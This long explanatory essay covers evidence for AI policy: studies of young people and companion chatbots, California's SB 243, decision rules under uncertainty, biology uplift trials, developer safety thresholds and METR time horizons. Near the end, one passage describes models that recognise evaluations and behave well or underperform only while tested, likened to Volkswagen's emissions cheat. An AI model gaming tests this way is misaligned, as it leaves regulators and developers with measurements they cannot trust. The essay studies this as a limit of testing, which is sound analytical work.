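Researchers have surveyed young people about AI but have run hardly any trials with them. Gallup and a laboratory at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Those who used it as a friend were lonelier. The researchers wrote that they could not tell whether using AI this way caused loneliness, loneliness led people to use it this way, or something else explained both.

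Most of the young people who used AI companions still had at least one strong friendship in person. About 33% of the sample used a companion, and about 93% had such a friendship. Even if everyone in the other 7% used a companion, 26% of the sample, or nearly four in five companion users, would still have a close friend they see in person.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier use at the start had no significant direct link to wellbeing a year later (−0.03 standard deviations). The researchers instead emphasize an indirect link. Early heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and heavy users at the second survey had lower wellbeing and spent less time with other people.

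The second half of that chain compares answers from the same survey. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for people's wellbeing a year earlier, but something that happened during that year could still confound the comparison. They also lost 63% of the original sample.

### How far the social media pattern is repeating

Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025), with Przybylski as senior author, warned in *From Social Media to Artificial Intelligence* that research on AI and children could repeat the mistakes of social media research. They argued that social media researchers treated one technology as the single cause of complicated trends, relied on poor measures and drew causal conclusions from correlations.

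Some chatbot researchers already use causal language for correlations. Fang and colleagues write in their summary that heavier use "correlated with" loneliness, but in the heading of the section on that finding, they write that daily usage "impacts" it. The Gallup researchers were more careful, as were Kirk and colleagues, who noted which of their comparisons were not randomized.

Measures of chatbot use have only partly improved. Fang and colleagues calculated time spent from ChatGPT's records instead of asking participants to estimate it, but time may be the wrong thing to measure. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that young adults' own accounts of depending on AI did not match measures based on time. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, daily hours of use made no difference to how much quitting helped, but people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more.

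Surveys also define companion use differently. Zhang and colleagues cite one in which about three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion, more than twice Gallup's 33%. Trying a companion app once is a different exposure from regularly treating ChatGPT as a friend, and a study that combines the two will be as hard to interpret as one that adds up all screen time.

Chatbot research also has the problem of blended outcomes. Kirk and colleagues combined depression, anxiety and general wellbeing into one score, which they justified by showing that the answers were closely related. Zhao and colleagues reported loneliness separately and found an effect on it but not on wellbeing. Combining the two into a single score might have hidden the effect on loneliness.

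Companies still hold the most useful data. Nobody outside OpenAI can check its weekly figures, and several of the company's employees co-wrote the study by Fang and colleagues. The trials also tested only adults, which is the largest gap in the social media experiments. The average participant in the OpenAI and MIT trial was almost 40.

Mansfield and colleagues recommend that researchers define the exact effect they want to estimate, replace self-reported hours with records of what people do, and include young people outside rich countries. They also want continuously updated reviews and ways for users to donate their data. These proposals are sensible, but the plan to begin with interviews and observational studies and run large experiments "eventually" is more doubtful. Because the products change every few months, that order could reproduce the delay that Orben and Matias want to avoid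 with minimum viable evidence.

### What is easier and harder to study

Chatbots are in some ways easier to study than social networks. A conversation leaves a transcript of everything the chatbot wrote to the user, whereas a teenager's Instagram feed from three years ago is very hard to reconstruct. Outside researchers can also run a model themselves and change one trait at a time, as Kirk and colleagues did, without permission from OpenAI or Meta, but they can't build a private copy of Instagram that includes a user's friends.

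Experiments have also come sooner with chatbots than with social media. The experiment in which people left Facebook for a month took place in 2018, fourteen years after the site launched. Fang and colleagues published their chatbot trial less than two and a half years after ChatGPT launched.

Chatbots change quickly, which makes the results harder to use. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that warmth towards the user rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was already close to the moderate level of warmth that made their participants most attached. Character.AI said in 2025 that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations (Los Angeles Times, 2026). If a cohort study had begun in 2024 with 15-year-olds who used Character.AI, they would have lost access to those conversations before the second survey.

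### California's companion chatbot law

Legislators have moved much faster than they did with social media. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law on companion chatbots, SB 243, in October 2025. That was a year after Garcia sued and less than three years after ChatGPT's launch, whereas Australia passed its minimum age for social media twenty years after Facebook's. Since January 2026, companies that offer companion chatbots in California have had to:

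- tell users that they are talking to an AI, if a reasonable person might think otherwise;
- follow and publish a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide and for referring users at risk to crisis services;
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human;
- take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from showing those minors sexually explicit images or urging them to engage in sexual conduct.

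People whom a violation injures can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

This was anticipatory regulation, because nobody had established that companion chatbots worsen teenagers' mental health. Some of the duties are easier to justify without that evidence than others. A crisis protocol is worth having even if chatbots cause no crises, since many people in crisis write to them. The case for the three-hour reminder depends on long sessions being harmful, and the best evidence for that in 2025 was the correlation Fang and colleagues found in adults.

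Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, on the same day. It would have kept minors from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He objected that it could amount to a complete ban for minors. Two US senators proposed such a ban nationally later that month in the GUARD Act. New York's law requiring companions to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services took effect in November. In 2026 much of the pressure came through the courts, including the New Mexico order on Meta's chatbots.

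From July 2027, companies must report to California each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. That number will have the same weakness as OpenAI's weekly figures, because it could rise if users became more distressed, if detection improved or if more people signed up. The reminder would be easier to evaluate. The law requires one at least every three hours, so a company could randomly assign some teenagers to get it every hour and others every three hours, then see whether the first group logged off sooner or slept better.

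## Why some harms give no usable record in advance

A trial of California's break reminders could give results within weeks because so many teenagers use companion chatbots. Some of the harms people fear from AI can't be studied this way in advance. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists AI-assisted biological attacks and AI systems operating outside human control among the risks for which evidence is growing but still unclear. One such event could kill a great many people, but until it happens researchers have no victims to survey or cohort to follow.

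### How much a quiet record rules out

ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and in the four years since, no AI system has caused a catastrophe on that scale. Statisticians use the rule of three to judge how reassuring such a record is. If something has not happened in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its probability per trial is below about 3/n. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a death could therefore still have a death rate of up to 1%.

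The rule estimates how likely an event could be before a record without it would be surprising. If the event has probability p in each trial, the chance of n trials without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n when n is large.

For four years without a catastrophe, the rule gives an upper limit of 3/4, or an average of 0.75 catastrophes a year. Because some years could have more than one, this corresponds to a 53% chance of at least one catastrophe in a given year. Hardly anyone believes the risk has been that high, but four years without a catastrophe are too few to rule it out. It would take about 300 such years to bring the limit down to 1% a year.

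We can still learn something by waiting, mostly about high risks. Suppose that in 2022 someone thought there was a 10% chance that AI posed a 20% annual risk of catastrophe, and a 90% chance that the annual risk was only 0.1%. After four years without a catastrophe, they should have lowered the 10% to about 4%. If the higher risk had been 1% a year, they should have lowered the 10% only to 9.7%. Those four years should therefore have changed the minds of people who expected disaster almost immediately, but they are barely relevant to anyone who feared a smaller annual risk.

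The rule of three also assumes that every trial has the same chance of failure. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart during its tenth launch in 1986. By the exact version of the rule, nine successes were compatible with a failure rate of up to 28% per launch. The tenth launch also took place on a much colder morning than the others, and the cold stiffened the rubber seals in the booster rockets.

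AI changes far more between releases than the shuttle did between flights. A new model may have abilities that no earlier model had, and hundreds of millions more people may use it. Four quiet years with weaker models are therefore poor evidence of how safe the next one will be. The next model could also be safer, since it may have better safeguards.

Challenger is a less useful precedent for acting without evidence. Casper and his co-authors say that the earlier successes were one reason engineers neglected safety warnings, so there was evidence of danger before the launch, though not in the count of successes and failures. Another problem is that people remember Challenger because it ended badly, while many other machines have kept working after nine successful runs.

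### When a rule is worth its cost

If the record can't settle how likely a catastrophe is, a government still has to decide what to do. One common approach compares expected costs and benefits. A rule is worth adopting when

p × s × L > C

where p is the probability of the harm, s is the share of that harm the rule would prevent, L is the size of the loss and C is the cost of the rule.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and a rule costing $1 billion a year would prevent 30% of the expected damage. The rule is worth its cost if the annual probability of the catastrophe is above 1 in 300, or about 0.33%. But regulators would need about 900 years without a catastrophe to conclude from the record alone, with 95% confidence, that the risk was below that level.

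The share of the damage a rule prevents (s) can matter just as much as the probability of the harm (p) and its size (L), though supporters of a rule often concentrate on p and L. Three months after Australia's social media ban began, the share of children with an account had fallen by only about 10 percentage points. If the AI rule in the example prevented 3% of the damage instead of 30%, the catastrophe would have to be ten times as likely to justify the rule.

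The probability should also cover only the risk AI adds beyond what search engines and other existing tools already create. Bommasani and colleagues want policymakers to focus on this marginal risk. If a terrorist could have carried out the same attack with a search engine and a textbook, a rule about AI would not have prevented it.

### When waiting pays

Besides adopting the rule now or never adopting it, the government could wait and decide later. The standard analysis of this choice comes from environmental economics. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered an owner who could develop land now or preserve it for the time being, knowing that development was irreversible and that more information might arrive later.

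The OECD's *Quasi-option value* works through such a choice for a forest that might contain valuable genetic information. Keeping the forest is worth 320 if the information proves valuable and 60 if it does not. If the two outcomes are equally likely, committing now to keep it permanently is worth 190 on average. Clearing it immediately is worth 200, so an owner who compares only these two options will clear it. Clearing it later is worth 140 either way. An owner who waits can keep the forest if the information proves valuable and clear it if it doesn't, which is worth (320 + 140) / 2 = 230 on average.

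The extra value comes entirely from the information. Fisher, one of the two economists, restates the model in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) and stresses that postponing the decision would gain the owner nothing if she learned nothing in the meantime. She must also still be free to act on what she learns.

Waiting keeps both choices open for the forest, but waiting to regulate a dangerous technology may not, because the harm could come first. The OECD chapter makes this point about climate change, where the money spent on control may be unrecoverable, but the warming may also be irreversible and the damage grows while governments wait.

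Suppose there is a 20% chance that a type of AI model is dangerous. If it is, a rule costing $10 billion would prevent $100 billion of damage, provided the rule is in force before the harm occurs. A study will show in a year whether the danger is real.

| Choice | Calculation (billions of dollars) | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the rule now | 0.2 × 100 − 10 | 10 |
| Wait for the study, if the harm can't come within the year | 0.2 × (100 − 10) | 18 |
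| Wait for the study, if a real danger has a 60% chance of causing the harm within the year | 0.2 × 0.4 × (100 − 10) | 7.2 |

Waiting is better in the second row because the government avoids spending $10 billion in the four cases out of five where the model is safe. It is worse in the third row because the answer often comes too late to prevent the harm. The two choices are equally good when the chance of the harm coming before the answer is about 44%.

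Collingridge worried that control becomes more expensive as a technology spreads, but that increase affects this result less than one might expect. If the harm can't occur within the year, the rule's cost would have to rise fivefold, to $50 billion, before waiting became the worse choice.

The example also makes waiting look better than it should, because it assumes a study that gives a clear answer in one year. Studies of social media can take four years or more, and many have been inconclusive. If a catastrophe gives no warning, the clearest evidence of the danger would be the catastrophe itself. Waiting is more sensible when researchers can learn about the danger without anyone being harmed, for example by testing what a model can do.

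There are few estimates of how much the value of waiting matters in practice. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests, which found that this value justified some extra conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how much the forests benefit the rest of the world. The same may be true of AI, where people disagree so much about the size of the risk that accounting for the value of waiting is unlikely to settle the argument.

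### Disasters that leave no observers

A long record without disasters could also be misleading, because a disaster that prevented people from existing would leave nobody to observe it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people will therefore systematically underestimate how often such disasters happen.

One example is a huge volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a given period and that humanity has only a 10% chance of surviving. Suppose there are 200 planets like Earth. The volcano erupts on 100 of them, and people survive on 10 of those. People also remain on the 100 planets with no eruption, so only 10 of the 110 planets with people, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. If the survivors take 9% as the chance of an eruption, they will underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

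This error is larger for disasters that people are less likely to survive. For events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this reasoning neglects what people can infer from having survived at all. Suppose geologists find one eruption in eleven periods, and compare a dangerous world, where the chance of an eruption is 50% per period, with a safer one, where it is 1 in 11. With a 10% chance of surviving each eruption, Thomas's argument works out as follows:

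1. Life lasts all eleven periods on 39% of safer worlds but on only 0.14% of dangerous ones. Survival therefore favours the safer world by about 280 to 1.
2. Among worlds where life has survived, a record of exactly one eruption is about four times as common on dangerous worlds as on safer ones. Taken alone, this step favours the dangerous world by about 4 to 1.
3. Together, the two pieces of evidence favour the safer world by about 72 to 1.

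Treating the eruptions like coin flips and ignoring the danger to observers would give the same 72 to 1. Thomas believes Ćirković and his co-authors went wrong by concentrating on the second step and overlooking the first.

Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian whose existence doesn't depend on Earth's volcanoes. If she studies Earth's history and finds few eruptions, she should conclude that eruptions are rare. Jack, who lives on Earth, has the same geological evidence, and it supports the same conclusion for him even though he could not have observed a fatal eruption.

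This reply seems right to me only in that any reader can check the arithmetic. Thomas acknowledges that one of its premises is controversial.

The premise concerns how people should reason about chances when the outcome affects how many observers there are. Even if Thomas is right, the reply works only for long records. Someone who sees a coin land tails 1,000 times in a row should conclude that heads is very unlikely, but four tails in a row would not justify that confidence, and the record for AI is four years long.

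The dispute also matters only for disasters that would leave almost nobody alive. An AI-assisted attack that killed a million people would leave billions of witnesses. Ćirković and colleagues were writing mainly about natural hazards such as asteroids, and they note that the distant past usually provides little evidence about the hazards people create.

### Sunstein's precautionary principles

Many treaties and laws address such uncertainty with a precautionary principle, under which regulators should guard against a possible harm before they have firm evidence of it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has criticized the broadest version of this principle but defended narrower ones.

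Sunstein (2003) sums up the broad version of the precautionary principle as "better safe than sorry" and argues that it is paralysing, because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk. A regulator who took the principle literally could not choose any of them. In *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein proposes a narrow "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for the most serious risks, combined with close attention to costs and benefits.

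Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, sets out two principles. The first is that when regulators don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later, much as an investor pays for the right to buy a share at a fixed price.

In the example of the dangerous AI model, such an option might be a $1 billion system for monitoring models and imposing the rule quickly. Suppose it cut the chance of the harm coming first from 60% to 30%. The expected net benefit of waiting would then be 0.2 × 0.7 × (100 − 10) − 1 = $11.6 billion, which is better than adopting the full rule immediately ($10 billion) or waiting without the system ($7.2 billion). But the system is worthless if the harm gives no warning, so its value depends on whether tests or near misses can reveal the danger in advance.

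The second principle tells regulators to take special precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible. Sunstein gives three reasons:

- people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses;
- politicians may delay without good reason when the costs of a precaution are immediate and the benefits are distant;
- regulators sometimes face uncertainty, where they can't assign probabilities, rather than risk, where they can.

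The first two reasons describe mistakes that careful use of the decision rule would correct, so they don't justify spending more than the expected loss. Only the third could justify spending more, because the decision rule requires a probability and under uncertainty there isn't one.

### Probabilities without a base rate

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think policymakers should not act on speculative estimates when the probability of a harm is unknown. Artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at almost all cognitive tasks) has no base rate, because there are no comparable cases in which to count how often a harm has happened. In a passage of their book *AI Snake Oil* that Casper and colleagues quote, they call estimates of its risk "not meaningful" because "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions".

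The objection seriously weakens the decision rule. Bommasani and colleagues report that some experts think the less established risks are decades away, while others believe AI could cause society-wide harm within months. The rule that costs $1 billion a year and prevents 30% of a $1 trillion loss would be worth $30 million a year to an expert who puts the annual probability of that loss at 0.01%, and $15 billion a year to one who puts it at 5%. If neither probability can be checked, each valuation is only that expert's opinion expressed in dollars.

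However, a government can't avoid the judgement by declining to estimate. If it rejects that rule because of its cost, it is acting as if the annual probability were below 1 in 300, and it has no past data for that belief either. Without a base rate, it has good reason to distrust precise numbers and to prefer measures that would be worth having across a wide range of probabilities, but no reason to conclude that the risk is small.

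Precaution can also do harm. A strict approval rule for mental health chatbots might have delayed Therabot, which reduced depression in its trial, and left some patients ill longer. These losses belong in C, but they are easy to leave out because nobody can identify the patients a delayed treatment would have helped. Some of these losses are also irreversible, so the argument from irreversibility doesn't always favour regulation.

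A large enough possible loss can also justify almost anything. If we value each of 8 billion lives at $10 million, human extinction would cost $80 quadrillion. A rule that cut a one-in-a-million annual risk of extinction by a tenth would then be worth $8 billion a year, and it is easy to think of disasters that nobody can prove are less likely than one in a million. But the same rule might also raise the risk by one in ten million, for example by shifting research to a less careful developer, which would cancel the benefit. Nobody can measure either effect, so the calculation can't show whether the rule is worth adopting.

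One way to limit such speculation is to require a positive reason to think a particular disaster could happen, beyond the fact that nobody has ruled it out. The California report describes evidence that could supply such a reason. Governor Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, on the ground that California's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". In the report, evidence includes theory, modelling, simulation and comparison with past cases, as well as observed harm. Bommasani and colleagues write that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would do extensive damage.

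The nuclear example shows that theory can be enough to predict harm, but it is an unusually favourable case. Physicists could predict the damage because they had measured how much energy a splitting atom releases. No comparable theory predicts what a new AI model will do, and the California report itself describes current methods of evaluating models as "nascent and ad hoc".

Asteroids may be a more helpful comparison. Ćirković and colleagues point out that astronomers now learn more about impact risk by searching the sky for nearby objects than by counting and dating craters. The search lets astronomers estimate the risk of a disaster that no human has witnessed, using evidence that doesn't depend on who survived earlier impacts.

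Researchers could estimate the probability of an AI-assisted biological attack by dividing it into steps, such as whether a model gives useful help, whether someone tries to use it, and whether that person can get the materials and make them work. They can study the first step in a laboratory before any attack takes place. The number of people who would try is much harder to estimate, and an error there would affect the final probability however well they had measured the other steps.

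## Capability tests as a substitute for observed harm

To find out whether a model would give an attacker useful help, researchers use capability evaluations, which are tests of what an AI model can do, made before or apart from any harm. Companies and governments treat the results as a leading indicator, meaning a measurement they expect to change before the harm occurs. The reasoning from a test score to a danger runs:

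1. A model scores well on a test of a dangerous skill.
2. Therefore it can do the task that the test stands for.
3. Therefore a person who uses it can do more than they could with existing tools.
4. Therefore serious harm becomes more likely.

Each inference needs its own evidence. To infer from a score that a model can do a real task, testers have to show that the test resembles the task and that the model had not already seen the answers in training. To infer that the model would help people do the task, they need an experiment in which some people have the model and others don't, because a chatbot could describe a procedure perfectly and still be useless to someone who can't carry it out. The last inference, that this help would lead to harm, depends on what attackers and the police would do, which no test of a model can measure.

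Someone who gives each of the three inferences a 60% chance of holding, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all three together only a 22% chance. But harm by this route requires all three, so strong evidence against any one is enough to rule it out. If a model can't help with a task, the number of attackers who want its help doesn't matter. Capability tests are therefore better for ruling out a danger than for establishing one, provided the testers have seen the best the model can do.

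### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have long made this kind of substitution. When an outcome such as stroke is rare or slow to appear, they may measure a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure.

Suppressing extra heartbeats turned out to be a bad surrogate for preventing deaths after a heart attack. In the 1980s doctors knew that heart attack survivors who had many extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats, so doctors prescribed them believing they saved lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that belief on about 1,500 survivors whose extra beats the drugs had already reduced. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, more than double the death rate in the placebo group, where 26 of 743 had died.

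The extra heartbeats did predict death, but a drug that removed them could still kill in another way. To validate a surrogate, researchers need trials that measure both the surrogate and the real outcome. They have many such trials for blood pressure but none for AI-assisted biological attacks, because the outcome data would have to come from real attacks. They can still test an intermediate step, which is whether models that score well in biology make people better at biology.

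### Trials of AI help to novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that stood in for more dangerous work. The researchers gave a random half of them internet access and the leading large language models (LLMs, the type of AI behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. The other half had only the internet.

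Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). This is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. The most likely interpretation of these results is that AI helped modestly.

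The same generation of models helped novices much more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology tests from about 5% to over 17%, an increase of about three and a half times. The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. A regulator who saw only this trial would expect a much larger effect in the laboratory than Hong and colleagues found.

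Hong and colleagues suspect that novices could not recognize wrong answers, or did not know what to ask. Participants with AI rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone do it. Those who used AI more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this.

Most other trials have been too small to be conclusive. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one with 15 teams, one with 30 experts and one with 8 people in a laboratory, none of which found a significant effect. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) warns that the results of such trials depend on the participants, the tasks and the time allowed, and that people often cite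 the results in release decisions without knowing where the assumptions behind them fail.

The results also become outdated quickly. Hong and colleagues published six months after their last session, and the models they tested are now more than a year old. They warn against treating their estimate as a worst case, since models and their users will both improve.

### Marginal risk depends on the comparison

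Trials like these measure marginal risk, and the answer depends on which existing tools the researchers choose for the comparison.

Hong and colleagues compared AI with the internet, while the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares two AI models. Reflection, an AI developer, gave some novices an early version of its new model, Beam, and others an existing model, Kimi K3, and compared the plans they wrote for a hypothetical biological task. Nobody tried the plans in a laboratory, and the result was not statistically significant. Reflection used the result as one input when it judged how much risk Beam's release would add.

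That comparison suits a company deciding whether to release one model, because an attacker could use Kimi K3 anyway, but it is a poor guide for a government deciding how to treat AI as a whole. Suppose ten companies in turn each release a model that makes an attacker 10% more likely to succeed than the previous model did. A small trial would probably miss each increase, but together they make success 2.6 times as likely. OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework allows for a similar gradual increase in risk, since it lets the company relax its requirements under certain conditions if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

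### How developers attach safeguards to thresholds

In each of these frameworks, a company names a dangerous capability, tests its models for it, and promises specific protections if a model reaches it. OpenAI's 2025 framework has two levels. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and needs safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level could open new routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards during development as well. Google DeepMind's framework, as revised in September 2025, sets "critical capability levels" and uses tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches one. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. The current version, 3.4, took effect in July 2026 and was the third revision in about ten weeks.

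Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows how such a threshold can work under uncertainty. Anthropic's policy at the time required stronger protections if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the stronger protections, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), but applied them anyway. In one controlled trial listed in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, people with Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as people without it.

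Anthropic's policy reverses the usual standard of proof. A civil jury would ask whether Opus 4 was more likely than not to be dangerous, but under the policy, doubt was enough to justify added protections. This low standard is easier to defend because the measures were narrow. Software screened conversations in real time for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and more than 100 security controls protected the model from theft. The measures required some extra computing and blocked some questions from legitimate users. Anthropic also said it might remove the protections if later tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold, so a false alarm would have been easy to correct.

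The weakness of these tests is that the company writes the threshold, runs the test and judges the result. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, the policy it published in May 2025 contained no public definition of ASL-4, even though Anthropic announced that it had ruled out the need for that level. Without a public definition, outsiders can hardly check whether a model needs ASL-4.

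Another of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that doubles the pace of AI progress by helping with the research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November 2026 in which the company said it had met this threshold. Anthropic based the decision on its rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, and basing a decision on a forecast fits the idea of anticipatory regulation.

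Outsiders can check little of that forecast. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined the effect of AI on research at Anthropic that autumn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Social media researchers had similar trouble with Meta's emergency changes to its feed. METR could at least publish its main conclusions and tell readers which ones depended on redacted evidence.

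### Time horizons and a regulator's lead time

METR also produces the best-known measurement of how fast AI is improving. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. Skilled people do a set of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and METR records how long each task takes them.
2. An AI agent attempts every task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people needed.
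4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses one half.

The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long an AI can work alone. Agents usually finish much faster than people do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about one hour in March 2025, and in November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

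If the trend holds, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) in t months, or about tenfold a year. The table shows how much it would grow during some delays a regulator might face.

| Delay | Length | Growth in the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR evaluates a model | 2 weeks | 9% |
| Hong and colleagues publish after their last session | 6 months | 3 times |
| Australia's social media ban starts after the vote | 12 months | 10 times |
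| A slow study of social media goes from funding to publication | 4 years | 10,000 times |

The last row shows that a government can't study frontier models as slowly as researchers studied Instagram. It would be a poor forecast, since few trends of this kind last four years.

Suppose a regulator decided to require new safeguards once models could do a month of skilled work, about 160 hours. Starting from 27 hours, that is 2.6 doublings, or about nine months away. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that differences in how fast people work could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the doubling time changes by less than 10%. A 2.3-fold error would move the date about four months earlier or later, so the regulator would have between five and thirteen months.

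A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people may not always make it harder for an AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks.

Some capability tests give almost no warning. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and frontier models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup. A regulator could not have told from the March scores whether that improvement would take months or years, because a score near zero doesn't show how close a model is to improving. A useful early-warning test also needs easier tasks, so that scores start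 to rise before models are dangerous.

The real lead time is even shorter, because METR mostly reports on models after their public release, and companies have them earlier. But most of the delay in the table comes from doing the research and making the rule. A legislature that agreed in advance on the threshold and the response would only have to wait for the test.

### When the score is wrong

All of this assumes that testers measure what a model can do, but their tests may understate it. GPT-6.2 Astra's score rose from 70.3% to 100% on a setup that ARC Prize had adapted for OpenAI's models. The difference came from elicitation, which means finding the tools and instructions that bring out a model's best performance. Attackers can keep working on elicitation for years after a release, while a tester may have two weeks. A low score is therefore reassuring only if the testers tried about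 as hard as an attacker would.

Tests also saturate, meaning models solve nearly everything in them. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) notes that most tasks behind the original time horizons took people eight hours or less. From May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its task set at the time. A saturated test can show that a model is beyond some level, but not how far beyond. Replacing the test is expensive because METR has to pay skilled people to spend days on each new task.

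A high score can also mislead, because testers prefer tasks that a computer can mark. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to verify. METR has started to include tasks that need judgement. In one such task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

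Companies' own records of everyday work show the same gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how its coding agents perform inside the company. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs OpenAI's models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such data with forecasts based on benchmarks. One of these estimates put the length of task that AI could complete with 80% reliability in September at 26.7 hours. This was 133 times OpenAI's figure for real work, which would then be about 12 minutes.

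The factor of 133 is too uncertain to rely on. Naam's larger number comes from converting a different index to METR's scale, and some tasks inside a company may be impossible for anyone. But the direction is plausible, because METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than most paid work. How much this difference matters depends on the danger. A hacker knows at once whether a break-in has worked, so cyberattacks resemble METR's tasks more closely than most office jobs do. The trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that laboratory biology resembles them less.

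A model may also recognize that it is in a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only while the test was running, so regulators' accurate measurements did not show how much the cars polluted on the road. A model that behaved well or performed poorly only during evaluations would create the same problem, and repeating the test would not help. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this as a limitation of its safety case, noting that models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes. This problem weakens the use of tests to rule out a danger more than any other fault in testing.

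### Training compute as a crude indicator

Regulators also use an indicator that requires no test of the model. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train it. For language models a common approximation is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × words or word fragments in the training data

where the parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion word fragments needs about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is above the 10^25 at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and below the 10^26 in California's law on frontier models.

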